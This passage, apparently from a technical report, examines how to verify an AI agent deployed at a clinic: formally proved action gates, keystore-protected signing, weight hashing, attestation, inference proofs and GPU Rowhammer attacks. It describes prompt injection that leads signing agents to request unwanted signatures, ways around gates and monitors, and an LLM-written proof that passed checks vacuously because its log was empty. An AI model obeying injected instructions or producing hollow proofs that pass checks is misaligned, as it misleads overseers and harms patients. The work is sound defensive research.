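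In the PocketFlow version, the policy lets an agent read files only inside one folder, use only listed tools and take only a limited number of steps. Dafny took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds to check each route through the framework. The clinic's supplier could write a similar policy for three actions: move an appointment, send a letter, and refer a letter to the receptionist. The proof could establish that the gate never moves an appointment for anyone except the sender, but not that a letter is truthful, because the method covers only properties of the action and its arguments, and judging truth requires interpreting the text.

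The theorem applies to a real machine only if every outside effect passes through the verified framework. Moon and Varshney call this condition effect exclusivity, and it is essentially the fourth premise. Their proof shows that the gate makes the right decision about everything that reaches it. The proof does not rule out bypasses, which the operating system, the network and the handling of passwords must prevent. The result also depends on the Dafny tools, on a small piece of code that turns the model's text into typed actions, and on the policy itself.

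The policy turned out to be a weakness. Moon and Varshney had language models write the specifications and proofs, and tested the method on two agents. When the template for the safety policy did not fit the second agent, one version of their pipeline left the relevant record empty. The statement that every recorded action was permitted was then true because there were no recorded actions, and it passed all three of the pipeline's quality checks. At the clinic, a proof that every logged appointment change is legitimate would be worthless if the gate never wrote to the log, so somebody has to read the theorem to see what was proved.

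Dobrin and Chmiel used automated provers to verify a narrower property, that the function that decides each request fails closed. They verified it once on a mathematical model and once on the production code. Their proof has the same limit, since it covers only requests that reach the function.

### Cheaper proofs for larger programs

The standard example of a verified program is seL4, a small operating system kernel. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), verifying it took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. Few suppliers of clinic software could pay for that much work.

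With AI, such work now takes much less effort. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the verification company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software with huge numbers of generated inputs. Claude turned the existing tests into mathematical specifications, then proved that the code would not crash on any permitted input. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports that the proofs ran to 180 million lines. A separate proof checker, Rocq, confirmed the results.

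OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 processor instructions, or roughly 33 lines per instruction. At that ratio, a program the size of GCOS III would need about 7 to 10 million lines, a small fraction of what Claude produced. Anderson's third condition assumed that people would do the analysis, so the limit on size is looser now than in 1972. A limit remains because people still have to understand the specification.

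The proofs also establish different properties. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification requires, whereas the library proofs show mainly that programs do not crash or misuse memory. The library proofs are useful for a filter that opens attachments from strangers. While working on them, Claude found hundreds of bugs, including one in an image decoder that appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input. A gate needs the stronger proof that it meets its specification, because a gate that never crashes may still approve every request. Google DeepMind has produced a proof of this kind for a larger program. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that AI agents wrote millions of lines of proof to show that the messaging app Signal's compiled encryption library matches its specification.

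Both projects verified compiled files, which suits a measured boot. The supplier can use the verified file's hash as the reference value, and attestation then confirms that the server loaded exactly the verified program. Dafny's output for PocketFlow was Python source code, which needs a large interpreter to run. The measurement can include the interpreter, but the proof does not cover it.

Errors below the proved code can still matter. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports a buffer overflow in the runtime software beneath a verified version of the compression program zlib. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* (2026) notes that the library proofs apply only to single-threaded programs for RISC-V processors in a simplified model of Linux. The clinic's server has an Intel or AMD processor and runs many threads at once, so its supplier would need new proofs. The probe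 has to run in an inference program that spreads its work across thousands of GPU threads, which is even further from what the existing proofs cover.

### A signing key the agent cannot read

A gate can enforce its decisions on other machines by signing what it approves. The health network could refuse any calendar change that lacks a signature from the clinic's gate, so it would reject changes from a program that bypassed the gate. This works only if no other program can use the signing key.

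*Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) describes a system designed at Huawei for agents that sign documents and software. The signing key stays inside a hardware keystore, such as a TPM, which returns only signatures. This prevents the key from being stolen but not from being misused, because the keystore will sign anything that arrives through a valid session. For example, a hostile instruction hidden in an e-mail could lead the agent to request a signature its operator didn't want.

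The design therefore puts four layers of checks in front of the keystore. The first two register the agent and tie each session to the user's original request. The third applies fixed rules. The most important is a commitment, in which the operator registers the hash of the document to be signed before the agent reads anything from outside, and the system refuses to sign any other document. The fourth layer is a language model that judges whether the request matches what the user asked for. If the operator hasn't registered a hash, a person must approve the signature.

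In tests of three models with instructions hidden in the material the agents read, 26 of 144 attacks (18.1 percent) succeeded without the full protection, and none succeeded with it. In 108 of the trials without full protection, the key was already in the keystore and only the other layers were missing. Eighteen of those attacks still obtained a signature, so keeping the key in the keystore was not enough. The fully protected system completed all 10 legitimate tasks that the models attempted.

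These attack tests ran on SoftHSMv2, a program that imitates a hardware keystore but offers no physical protection. The researchers ran only integration and speed tests on a real TPM. They argue that the attack results would carry over, which is convincing for the commitment because the system compares the hashes before the request reaches the keystore. The claim that nobody can extract the key rests on the TPM's design, not on these experiments. Signing took about 10 milliseconds with SoftHSMv2 and 350 with the TPM, or 1.1 and 1.4 seconds when the language model also reviewed the request. These delays would be acceptable for the clinic's letters.

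When no hash was registered, all 60 attacks failed because the request for human approval expired unanswered, so the test does not measure how often a busy receptionist would approve a bad request. The language model can't be relied on in that person's place, since it blocked no attacks in one set of 60 trials where it was the only defense.

The clinic can't register its letters in advance, because nobody knows what patients will write, but it could use the same mechanism after each letter is drafted. When the filter passes a draft, it could register the draft's hash with the gate, which would sign only a letter with that hash. A letter that skipped the filter or changed afterward would get no signature. The filter could still misclassify a draft, however.

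Sambrook and Sovio also warn against sharing a key between the agent and people. Ordinary signing tools access the keystore directly and bypass all four layers, so a shared key would create the kind of second route that the premise rules out.

### A model on someone else's server

Some clinics would rent access to a model rather than run their own. In Jin and colleagues' proof-of-guardrail system, the measured wrapper calls such a model over the internet. The wrapper can still check all the text that passes through it and control every action on the clinic's side, so the filter and the gate can stay where they are.

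The clinic cannot run the probe itself because the hidden states are in the provider's data centre, so it would have to rely on the provider to run one. Some actions may also bypass the gate. If the provider lets the model search the web or run code on the provider's own servers, the model does so before any reply reaches the clinic. The supplier should switch these features off, but would have only the provider's assurance that they are off.

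The wrapper also cannot identify which model produced a reply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a way to check. The provider publishes a cryptographic commitment to a model's weights, then supplies a proof with each reply that those weights produced it. The check does not depend on any chip's secret key. On Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters, a single GPU processed about 110 tokens a second this way. The proof for a 1,024-token request was about 19 megabytes and took about 17 seconds to check.

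FlashProve's overhead was about 72 times ordinary inference per GPU, and 94 times at the heaviest load tested. A large provider could not sustain that on every request. For one clinic, though, the delay would be around half a minute per letter, and the provider could prove only a random sample. The developers do not promise that their paper, their formal proofs and the running code all describe the same system. FlashProve also identifies only the model, so the clinic would still need separate evidence about the filter. Attestation by the provider's hardware would add far less overhead, but the clinic would have to trust the hardware root.

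### A second copy of the weights

Even a perfect arrangement on the clinic's server does nothing about a copy of the weights that the owner runs on a laptop. Mickens and colleagues acknowledge that their machine, too, protects nobody unless models have to run on it, and they propose laws that would require this for dangerous models.

The copy can't change appointments if the health network requires the gate's signature. Letters are harder to protect because the owner can send e-mail from any account, and a patient has no reason to expect a signature. For the guarantee to cover letters, the network has to deliver them itself, for instance through a patient portal that accepts only signed messages. The guarantee doesn't cover anything the laptop can do without the network's cooperation.

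### An agent that runs code

The clinic's supplier might want the model to write and run short programs, for example to find free appointments across several calendars. If these programs run inside the measured environment with the same permissions as the inference program or the gate, a verifier can learn little from the measurement about what the server will do, because the hash covers only software loaded before the model wrote them.

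In 1972, Anderson similarly judged that a secure query system could be built on an existing computer if users could only submit queries, but existing machines offered no adequate protection once users could write programs. Moon and Varshney reach the same conclusion about agents. One can prove a strong guarantee for a framework that offers a few narrow actions, but if one of those actions is to run any command, the proof establishes only that the framework runs commands.

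The supplier can keep the narrow actions and still let the model write code. The code would run in a separate virtual machine that receives a copy of the free appointment times and has no network connection, no passwords and no access to the filter or the gate. It would return its result as a request to move one appointment, which the gate would check like any other. The supplier would then delete the virtual machine. The measured configuration has to include the rules that set up this virtual machine.

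With this arrangement, the trusted computing base also includes the software that isolates virtual machines, which is much larger than the gate. Moon and Varshney point out that engineers usually audit such isolation rather than prove it correct, and they cite a flaw in the Linux kernel that had gone unnoticed for nearly a decade. For the clinic, a fixed set of calendar searches written by the supplier would probably do the same job with much less software to trust.

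## What a hash of the weights identifies

An action gate that nothing can bypass is of limited use if the model behind it is not the one the supplier tested. The fifth premise is that the loaded files are the approved ones. A hash can establish this for any single file, however large, but the weights file is only one of several things that determine a learned model's output.

### Hashing and signing large files

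SHA-256 processes a file in order, and each step needs the result of the previous one. A modern processor core can hash roughly 2 gigabytes a second. At that speed, the clinic's 16 gigabytes of weights take about 8 seconds, and one terabyte, the scale of the largest models, takes just over eight minutes.

A Merkle tree shortens the wait. The computer cuts the file into pieces, hashes each piece, and then hashes the hashes in pairs until only one, called the root, remains. With four pieces, whose hashes are h₁ to h₄:

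root = H(H(h₁ || h₂) || H(h₃ || h₄))

The publisher signs only the root of the hash tree. Eight processor cores can hash different pieces at once, which cuts the hashing time from 500 seconds to about 63 if the disk can deliver 16 gigabytes a second. If the terabyte is split into 1,024 pieces, a machine can check one piece against the signed root using only that piece and ten other hashes, which total 320 bytes. The inference program can therefore check each piece as it loads and stop at the first one that fails.

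One signature is often not enough, because several organisations may have worked on the same model. Suppose the developer signs the original weights and the clinic's supplier then compresses them. The compressed file has a different hash, so the developer's signature does not cover it and the supplier has to sign the new file. The health network must then either trust the supplier's statement that the file came from the original, or repeat the compression and compare the hashes, which works only if the procedure produces the same file every time.

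In *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, Spoczynski and Melara (2025) of Intel Labs propose moving the hashing to the GPU, where the model runs anyway. They wrote SHA-256 and SHA-384 programs for Intel GPUs and combined them with Merkle trees. They report that checking a 100-gigabyte model takes seconds instead of minutes.

The gain over good processor code may be smaller than that. Spoczynski and Melara also estimate that a processor would need 50 to 100 hours to hash 10,000 models of 50 gigabytes each, which is 36 to 72 seconds per 100 gigabytes rather than "minutes". They also mention a delay of less than a millisecond per gigabyte, but this can apply only to weights already in the GPU's memory, because moving one gigabyte takes about 31 milliseconds at the 32 gigabytes a second they give for the connection between processor and GPU.

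A stronger reason to hash on the GPU is that it can prevent someone from changing the weights after the processor checks them but before the GPU receives them. However, the paper's sample program still allows such a change, because it reads the file to hash it and then has the machine learning library PyTorch read it from disk again. An attacker who swaps the file between the two reads gets an unapproved model past the check. The clinic's launcher should instead copy the weights into protected memory, hash that copy and run the model from it. Spoczynski and Melara's scheme also lacks hardware attestation for now, because the Intel feature it relies on to link protected virtual machines to GPUs was not yet available.

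### What the weights' hash leaves out

The other things that determine the model's output are mostly small files and settings. The supplier has to include each of them in the measurement.

| Item | What it does | A change at the clinic that the weights' hash would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | Converts text into numbered tokens and back | Two swapped entries make the model read "Tuesday" as "Thursday" |
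| Adapter | Adds a small set of separately trained weights to the model's own | The model loses its training against revealing other patients' details |
| Quantization | Stores or computes weights with fewer bits | The inference program rounds the approved weights to 4 bits as it loads them |
| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions | The rule about medication advice is missing |
| Sampling settings | Control how the program picks each token and when it stops | A lower length limit cuts off the sentence telling a patient when to call an ambulance |
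| Inference code | Runs the model and handles its input and output | A bug discards the most likely tokens |
| Numerical kernels | Carry out the arithmetic on the GPU | A close choice between two words goes the other way |

An adapter can be a small fraction of the model's size and still change its behaviour a great deal. Suppose the supplier has trained one that teaches the clinic's model to keep patients' details confidential. After a disk repair, the adapter's file is missing and the inference program starts without it. The model's weights still have the approved hash, so a report that lists only those weights doesn't reveal the problem.

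Experiments by Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, indicate how much a model's behavior could change while its original weights stay the same. They trained adapters to stop models from revealing protected details. Under hostile questioning, Ministral-8B revealed such details word for word in every trial without its adapter and in 18 percent of trials with it. The adapter added only about 2 percent to the number of weights.

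Inference code has caused problems in commercial services too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug at Anthropic that kept the most likely tokens from being chosen. The bug went unnoticed for weeks, and the model sometimes answered English questions with Thai or Chinese characters. The paper also cites tests of companies that serve the open model Kimi K2, which found that some companies' versions were only 61 to 72 percent similar to the reference version in how they called tools.

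The supplier can put the hashes of all these items in one list, called a manifest, and sign it. Settings that arrive with each request, such as the length limit, have no fixed file to hash. The measured program can instead store approved ranges for them and reject any request outside those ranges.

### Why equal files can give unequal outputs

The clinic's server may answer the same letter differently each time, even with identical files and settings. Programs usually pick tokens partly at random, though fixing the random seed removes that variation. Rounding can also cause differences. Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a limited number of digits, so the result of a long addition depends on the order of the steps.

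Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 4. Working from the left, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and the same happens at each later step, so the total is 1,000. If it adds the four small numbers first, it gets 16, and 1,016 rounds to 1,020. If this total is the score for the word "Tuesday", "Thursday" scores 1,010, and the model picks the word with the higher score, the first order produces "Thursday" and the second "Tuesday". Real hardware keeps more digits, so the errors are much smaller, but a model makes hundreds of choices when it writes a letter, and some of them are close. Once one word differs, everything after it can differ as well.

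The order changes because a GPU splits a long sum among many small processors, and how it splits the sum can depend on how much other work it has. Servers process several requests together in a batch to save time. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) describes GPU code in which the batch size determines how many parts a sum is split into. The reply to a patient's letter can therefore change if other letters arrive at the same moment. A different type of GPU may also split the sum differently. In one experiment that Karvonen and colleagues cite, a large Qwen model received the same input 1,000 times with no random sampling and produced 80 different outputs.

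Engineers have made considerable progress on repeatable output since 2025. Thinking Machines Lab introduced batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and developers of the widely used inference programs vLLM and SGLang adopted the idea. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), however, throughput fell by 56 percent when a single request that needed repeatable output forced the whole batch onto these slower kernels. *CoRun* (2026) describes a method with less overhead that pads every batch to the same shape, so that most ordinary kernels split the work the same way each time.

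Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested these modes in *Vosti* and found that batches are only part of the problem. A server may also read a long prompt in pieces of varying size, or reuse stored results from an earlier request. With one Llama model, vLLM's batch-invariant mode gave bit-identical scores in every comparison. With a small Gemma model, the scores matched in none of the 90 comparisons that varied how the server divided the prompt. All four deterministic set-ups they tried had some mismatches on that model.

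Their own inference engine, Vosti, passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. A computer-checked proof covers its scheduling and stored results, and an automated analysis covers its GPU kernels. It generated text 1.4 to 3.2 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode but more slowly than the ordinary modes. The guarantee covers only whether output is repeatable, not whether it is correct. It holds only for a fixed configuration, which includes the platform, so a server with another type of GPU may still give different replies.

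For the clinic, repeatability matters mainly after something goes wrong. If a patient receives a harmful letter, the supplier will want to reproduce it. With ordinary inference code, the supplier could not tell from a failed attempt whether someone had changed the model or the server had been busier when it generated the original letter.

### Detecting a substituted model

A clinic that rents access to a model cannot hash the model's weights. The provider could save money by secretly serving a smaller or more compressed model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a customer could detect the substitution without access to the weights.

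Classifiers trained on the models' text could not distinguish a model from its compressed 8-bit version. Their accuracy stayed around 50 percent, no better than guessing, although earlier classifiers had told unrelated models apart with about 98 percent accuracy. Standard tests of ability did little better. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2 percent on one test, and its compressed version scored 77.8. A statistical comparison of many outputs sometimes worked for larger models, but not if the provider used the compressed version for only one request in five, when it did no better than chance. A dishonest provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model.

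Checking for exact output matches failed for the opposite reason, since it would have flagged honest providers. On 100 trial questions with no random sampling, the outputs of commercial services never fully matched those of the same models on the researchers' own machines. The probabilities a model assigns to its tokens reveal more than the text does, but the provider can decline to disclose them.

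Cai and colleagues therefore favour TEEs. In their design, an open-source inference program runs inside the TEE and checks the weights against a stored hash before using them. The weights can stay secret, but customers then learn only that a given model name always refers to the same file. On an NVIDIA H100 GPU, TEE protection lowered throughput by 15 percent with one request at a time and by 3 percent with 64 at a time.

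Their argument against text-only tests is convincing for a customer who knows nothing about the provider's set-up. The cheap memory attacks of late 2025 have since weakened their argument for TEEs, because a provider could carry out such attacks in its own data centre.

### Binding a reply to its model and its monitor

Knowing that the approved model is on a server is not the same as knowing that it wrote a particular letter. Duddu and He's system, the Trusted Model Environment, signs a statement about each step inside a TEE. In simplified form, the statements for one of the clinic's letters would be:

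M = Sign(H(weights and adapter))

I = Sign(H(patient's letter))

P = Sign(H(system prompt, I, M, reply))

V = Sign(H(monitor, P, verdict))

Each signature also covers a fresh nonce from the verifier. Because P contains M and I, nobody can attach the reply to another model or another patient's letter without making P invalid. V ties the monitor's verdict to that reply. A health network that received all four statements could confirm that the approved monitor had judged this letter, which it could not learn from a start-up report. It would still have to read the verdict, since the system can also sign an unfavourable one, and compare the letter it was about to deliver with the one in P.

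The formulas leave out the tokenizer, the sampling settings and the kernels, so the network has to rely on the measurement of the program inside the TEE for these. The system also hashes the weights only once, at start-up, so a later change in memory would not affect M.

Hashing models of 7 to 9 billion weights took about a minute, or roughly 0.3 gigabytes a second at two bytes per weight. At that rate, a terabyte would take about an hour. The measurement code is in Python, and the estimate of 2 gigabytes a second suggests that a faster program could save most of that time. Signing added 0.07 to 0.13 percent to the running time when the hardware signed every batch, and about a twenty-fourth of that when the hardware attested a key once and the TEE then signed with it. The monitor took far longer than the signing, needing 8.6 seconds to judge an answer that the model had written in 2 or 3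 seconds.

### Checking without trusting the hardware

All of this depends on a sound hardware root, but two other methods can identify the model behind a reply without one.

In the simpler method, recomputation, a checker runs its own copy of the model on the same letter. The checker can feed the letter and the reply through the model together instead of generating the reply again. Karvonen and colleagues say this often achieves three to five times the throughput of generating text.

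Rounding still causes small differences, so the checker must measure how far each token is from the one it expected. Many inference programs choose a token by adding random noise to every candidate's score and taking the highest total. If the provider and the checker use the same seed, they add the same noise. Suppose "Tuesday" has a score of 2.0 and noise of 0.3, while "Thursday" has a score of 1.9 and noise of 0.1. The totals are 2.3 and 2.0, so the checker expects "Tuesday". If the reply contains "Thursday", the divergence is 2.3 − 2.0 = 0.3. One such token is weak evidence, but the checker can average the divergence over many tokens.

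In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly, and 300 tokens were enough to detect 4-bit compression almost perfectly. This is considerably better than the text-only tests that Cai and colleagues found inadequate. The provider does no extra computing and cannot tell in advance which replies will be checked. The method is weaker when the provider and the verifier use different GPUs. For one model, honest runs then differed more, which made a slight change in sampling temperature, the setting that controls randomness, hard to detect.

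Recomputation suits the clinic because its model's weights are public. The health network could run the model itself on a random sample of letters. This would give it the model's hidden states, so it could also calculate the activation probe's score instead of trusting the clinic's. But the health network would need permission to read patients' letters and a copy of the supplier's adapter and system prompt.

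The other method is a zero-knowledge proof, the kind that FlashProve supplies with each reply. It keeps the weights secret, and the checker needs neither the model nor a GPU. But it makes more work for the provider, which has to restate the whole computation as equations between whole numbers and account for every intermediate value. According to Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, zkLLM needs about 13 minutes to prove one pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens.

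Proving has become much faster. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same 400-billion-parameter model on which Anthropic tested FlashProve. FlashProve takes about nine seconds. *Sable* (2026) describes a system that takes 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second per weight per token. This is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM, partly because Sable ran on a faster GPU. If that rate held for the clinic's eight billion weights, a proof covering 1,024 tokens would take 4 to 6 seconds. Sable does not hide the weights, which does not matter for a public model, but the clinic would have to make sure that the proofs did not expose patients' letters.

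*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) goes further in the same direction with a method that commits to a model's internal values in about 6 milliseconds, whereas zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce a full proof for a comparable task. In exchange, the method relies on an experimentally tested assumption instead of a full cryptographic guarantee.

FlashProve's restrictions would rule it out for most clinics at present. It handles at most 1,024 tokens, which a three-page system prompt would exceed. It also works only with mixture-of-experts models, which use a fraction of their weights for each token. Finally, its proofs cover a version of the model that computes with whole numbers. Adding whole numbers gives the same result in any order, so this avoids the rounding problem, but the provider has to serve that version. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants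 to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that when researchers compared 192 replies from ordinary floating-point inference with the whole-number model's preferred tokens, none matched at every position. An honest provider that ran the ordinary version would therefore fail an exact check.

| Method | What the checker relies on | Cost | What else it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE attestation | The chip's maker, and nobody having tampered with the chip or its memory | 3 to 15 percent lower throughput in Cai and colleagues' test | Suitable hardware at the provider |
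| Recomputation | Its own copy of the model | One pass over each letter checked | The weights, the prompt and the letters |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Cryptography and the software that checks the proof | With FlashProve, 70 to 95 times the GPU time of ordinary prompt processing | A version of the model that the proof system supports |

Recomputation is a form of prompt processing, so it needs only a small fraction of the GPU time that a FlashProve proof takes. A proof makes sense mainly when the provider refuses to share its weights and the checker doesn't trust the provider's hardware.

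Neither alternative can replace attestation for the whole guarantee. Both show how a particular reply was produced, and the health network could hold each letter until the check was complete. If the filter is also a model, the same methods can confirm its result for that letter. But they provide no evidence about letters that nobody submitted for checking, so they can't show that every letter went through the filter.

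### Approving a model and its probe together

Every time the supplier retrains the model, the hash changes and the verifier needs a new reference value. A Merkle tree saves time if only a few layers have changed, because the computer can reuse the hashes of the unchanged pieces. Retraining the whole model usually changes nearly every piece, so the tree saves almost no time. An adapter is easier to update because it is smaller. One that is 2 percent the size of the clinic's model would take up about 320 megabytes, which a processor can hash in a fraction of a second.

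The activation probe makes updates harder because its numbers are meaningful only for the model the supplier trained it on. The probe in the earlier example, with w = (0.5, −1, 0.4) and b = −2, flagged the hidden state (2, −1, 3) with a score of 1.2. Suppose this state came from a patient's letter, and the retrained model produces the hidden state (2, 0.5, 3) for the same letter. The score is now 1 − 0.5 + 1.2 − 2 = −0.3, and the letter passes. The probe's file has not changed, so its hash is still on the approved list.

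A verifier that checks the model and the probe separately would accept this combination. If the list contains three versions of each, it allows nine pairs, although the supplier may have tested only three. The reference value should therefore cover the combination:

R = H(H(weights) || H(adapter) || H(probe) || H(settings))

The settings include the probe's alarm threshold, the layer it reads and the precision of the model's arithmetic. The launcher computes R at start-up and refuses any combination not on the list. Duddu and He's statement V creates a similar link for each reply by identifying the monitor and, through P, the model. But it records only which two components ran together, so the verifier still needs a list of tested pairs.

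This rule slows down urgent repairs. If the supplier discovers a serious fault in the model, it can hash the new weights within minutes of retraining, but it then has to run its trial letters through the new version, refit the probe and choose a new threshold. Until then, the clinic has to keep the faulty model running or let the receptionist answer the letters.

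## Changes after start-up

After the launcher accepts a combination of model, probe and settings, the clinic's server may run it for months. The sixth premise is that the approved files stay unchanged while they are in use, which a start-up check can't establish.

Security engineers refer to the interval between checking something and relying on it as the time-of-check to time-of-use gap. It can last a fraction of a second, as when a program hashes the weights and then reads them from disk again, or as long as the server stays on. Suppose the server starts at 7:00 and an intruder changes the filter's threshold in memory at 9:00. A report signed at 10:00 still contains the hashes from 7:00, so the health network cannot use it to detect anything that changed after that, either before or after the report was signed.

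### Three kinds of change

What a later measurement can establish depends on whether the change was supposed to happen.

| What changes | Example at the clinic | What a measurement can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Code or weights in memory | Someone alters the filter while it runs | Whether the memory still matches the approved file |
| State that grows in normal use | The model keeps notes about patients | Which program wrote the notes, and whether anyone has altered them since |
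| Weights that keep learning | An adapter retrains every night on the receptionist's corrections | Which program, data and starting weights produced today's version |

Code and weights have an approved value, so any difference from it is a fault or an attack, which a program can detect by hashing the memory again. The notes and conversation text are meant to change, so they have no approved value, and a hash can only identify their contents.

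Downloaded tools and ready-made adapters are easier to handle than notes, because the supplier can approve each file in advance and have the launcher hash it before use. Combinations are harder because, as Spoczynski and Melara note, a service may assemble models, adapters and prompt templates as it runs, and current attestation systems cannot cover such a combination efficiently. Ten adapters that the server can switch on or off separately produce 1,024 (2¹⁰) combinations to test. The clinic's supplier would do better to allow three or four combinations and have the launcher refuse the rest.

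### Flipped bits in GPU memory

A program can sometimes change memory that it has no permission to write to. Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge, and when a program reads one row of cells rapidly and repeatedly, charge can leak from neighbouring rows and flip bits there. This effect is called Rowhammer.

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to produce Rowhammer bit flips on a discrete graphics card, NVIDIA's RTX A6000. They found only eight flips in the four memory banks they tested, but a single flip in each of five image-recognition models reduced its accuracy from between 57 and 80 percent to about 0.1 percent.

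The damage depended on which bit flipped. These models stored each weight in 16 bits, five of which set its scale. Flipping the highest of the five from 0 to 1 multiplies a weight by 65,536, so 0.01 becomes about 655. Flips in the bits that hold a weight's digits changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that used bit flips to gain control of the GPU's memory, then altered one branch in the machine code of a mathematics library there. Accuracy fell from as much as 80 percent to zero. The weights were unchanged, so rehashing them alone would not have detected the attack, and a later check has to cover the library code as well. The attack also gave an ordinary program full control of the host computer, from which it could alter the filter and the action gate.

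NVIDIA first advised switching on error-correcting code (ECC), according to The Hacker News (2025). ECC stores extra bits with the data, and on these cards it can repair one flipped bit in each 16-byte block and detect two. It stopped both attacks. On the A6000, it uses about 6.5 percent of the memory and slows machine-learning programs by 3 to 10 percent, so some cloud companies leave it off.

Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, then got past ECC. They produced bit flips on four NVIDIA workstation cards (the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000) at 500 to 23,500 times the rate of earlier attacks. On an A6000 with ECC switched on, they caused 94 errors that ECC detected but could not repair, and one that it wrongly treated as repairable and passed on as good data.

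A detected error shuts down the GPU, roughly as a system that fails closed should. However, programs on the GPU keep running for about 10 milliseconds first, which was long enough for the researchers to take over the host if its IOMMU was off. The IOMMU is the hardware that limits which parts of main memory a device can reach. With the undetected error, the researchers could take over the host even with the IOMMU on. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* describes the takeover as working on all four cards, but the researchers tried it only on the A6000, because they rented the others and could not switch on ECC.

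Other cards with GDDR6 memory are probably vulnerable too. Tom's Hardware reports that another team tested 25 such cards and found bit flips in most. Neither team found any on cards with the newer GDDR6X, and the GPUThor researchers found none on cards with HBM, the memory in NVIDIA's main data-centre chips. This is limited evidence that those cards are safe, because ECC also appeared sufficient until someone found a more intense attack.

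According to a security notice from OSG (2026), a research-computing network, NVIDIA now recommends switching on both ECC and the IOMMU, watching for memory errors and unexpected resets, and using data-centre products where more assurance is needed. The notice warns against treating ECC as a complete defense. The Next Web reports that the researchers say a full fix requires new hardware.

All these attacks require the attacker to run a program on the same GPU. They are therefore a small risk to a clinic that runs only its supplier's software on its own card, and a larger one to a clinic that rents time on a shared card. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode assigns the whole GPU to one virtual machine, which keeps other customers' programs away from the clinic's data. The remaining risk is code that the clinic's own model writes, which the supplier can address by blocking that code's access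 to the GPU.

If the main model's accuracy collapsed, the receptionist would soon notice nonsense in its output. The same damage to a filter that is itself a model might go unnoticed, because a broken filter that passes everything produces no strange output. The launcher would detect this if it sent its test letters throughout the day as well as at start-up.

### A cached prompt with no file to hash

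An inference program usually stores its intermediate results for the system prompt in GPU memory and reuses them for every later request. These stored results can be wrong even when the prompt's file matches its hash.

Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, simulated bit flips in the stored results. In one test, which closely resembles the clinic's case, the system prompt told the model to decline requests for medical advice, and the researchers sent it 100 borderline requests. With 11 of the 30 flips at one bit position, the model refused properly and then made a medical claim anyway. This happened in only 12 of 2,670 replies, all to the same two requests.

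On difficult multiple-choice questions, a bit flip in memory changed 64 percent of the replies that had been correct but made only 3.8 percent of them wrong. An ordinary change in how the server grouped requests made 1.5 percent wrong. Almost all the new errors from the flip were on questions that the undamaged model sometimes got wrong anyway, so someone reading the output would have little reason to suspect a memory fault.

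In *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026) propose checking the memory itself for flipped bits. The program computes a checksum, a short value that changes if the data does, when it stores each block of results, and checks it before each use. This caught all 120 flips in their test with a negligible slowdown. A flip between the check and the use still goes undetected, but it affects only one batch of requests. Without the checksum, a flip could affect every request that uses the block until the program discards it. In one provider's records, some system prompts stayed in use for up to 20 hours.

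The developers of vLLM, the inference program in these experiments, declined a patch because they considered the threat implausible in current deployments. Their objection has some merit, since nobody has yet directed a real Rowhammer bit flip into a long-lived cached prompt. But the check seems worth adding because it has very little overhead and the faults are hard to see in the output.

### Rechecking a sample of layers

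Rechecking a whole model can take too long on a phone or other small device, so *AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) checks a few randomly chosen layers at a time. The system is meant for device makers who want to stop resellers from replacing a built-in model. The model runs outside the TEE, and the checks run inside it.

1. Before shipping the device, the maker adjusts each layer slightly so that its output on certain secret inputs contains a hidden string of about 20 bits, called a watermark.
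2. By default, a check takes place every 100 tokens. The TEE picks a few layers at random, such as 4 of 32, and receives copies of them.
3. The TEE runs the secret inputs through these layers and decodes the watermarks.
4. If a single bit is wrong, or the copies do not arrive in time, the system stops the model.

On a small ARM computer, the checks increased the time per token by 8 to 9 percent and energy use by about 7 percent. Running the whole model inside the TEE increased the time per token by 473 to 626 percent. The approved models passed every check. When the researchers retrained 4 of the 32 layers in a Llama model with eight billion weights, all 4 retrained layers failed, and when they retrained every layer, all 32 failed.

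Those changes were large, yet even the fully retrained model still got about 85 percent of the watermark bits right. A much smaller change, such as one flipped bit in a single weight, could leave every watermark bit intact, but the researchers did not test this. A hash of each layer would catch any change, so it would be a better check for the clinic.

Sampling itself can also miss a change. If a model has L layers, someone has altered m of them and each round checks k, the chance that one round misses them all is:

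P = C(L − m, k) / C(L, k)

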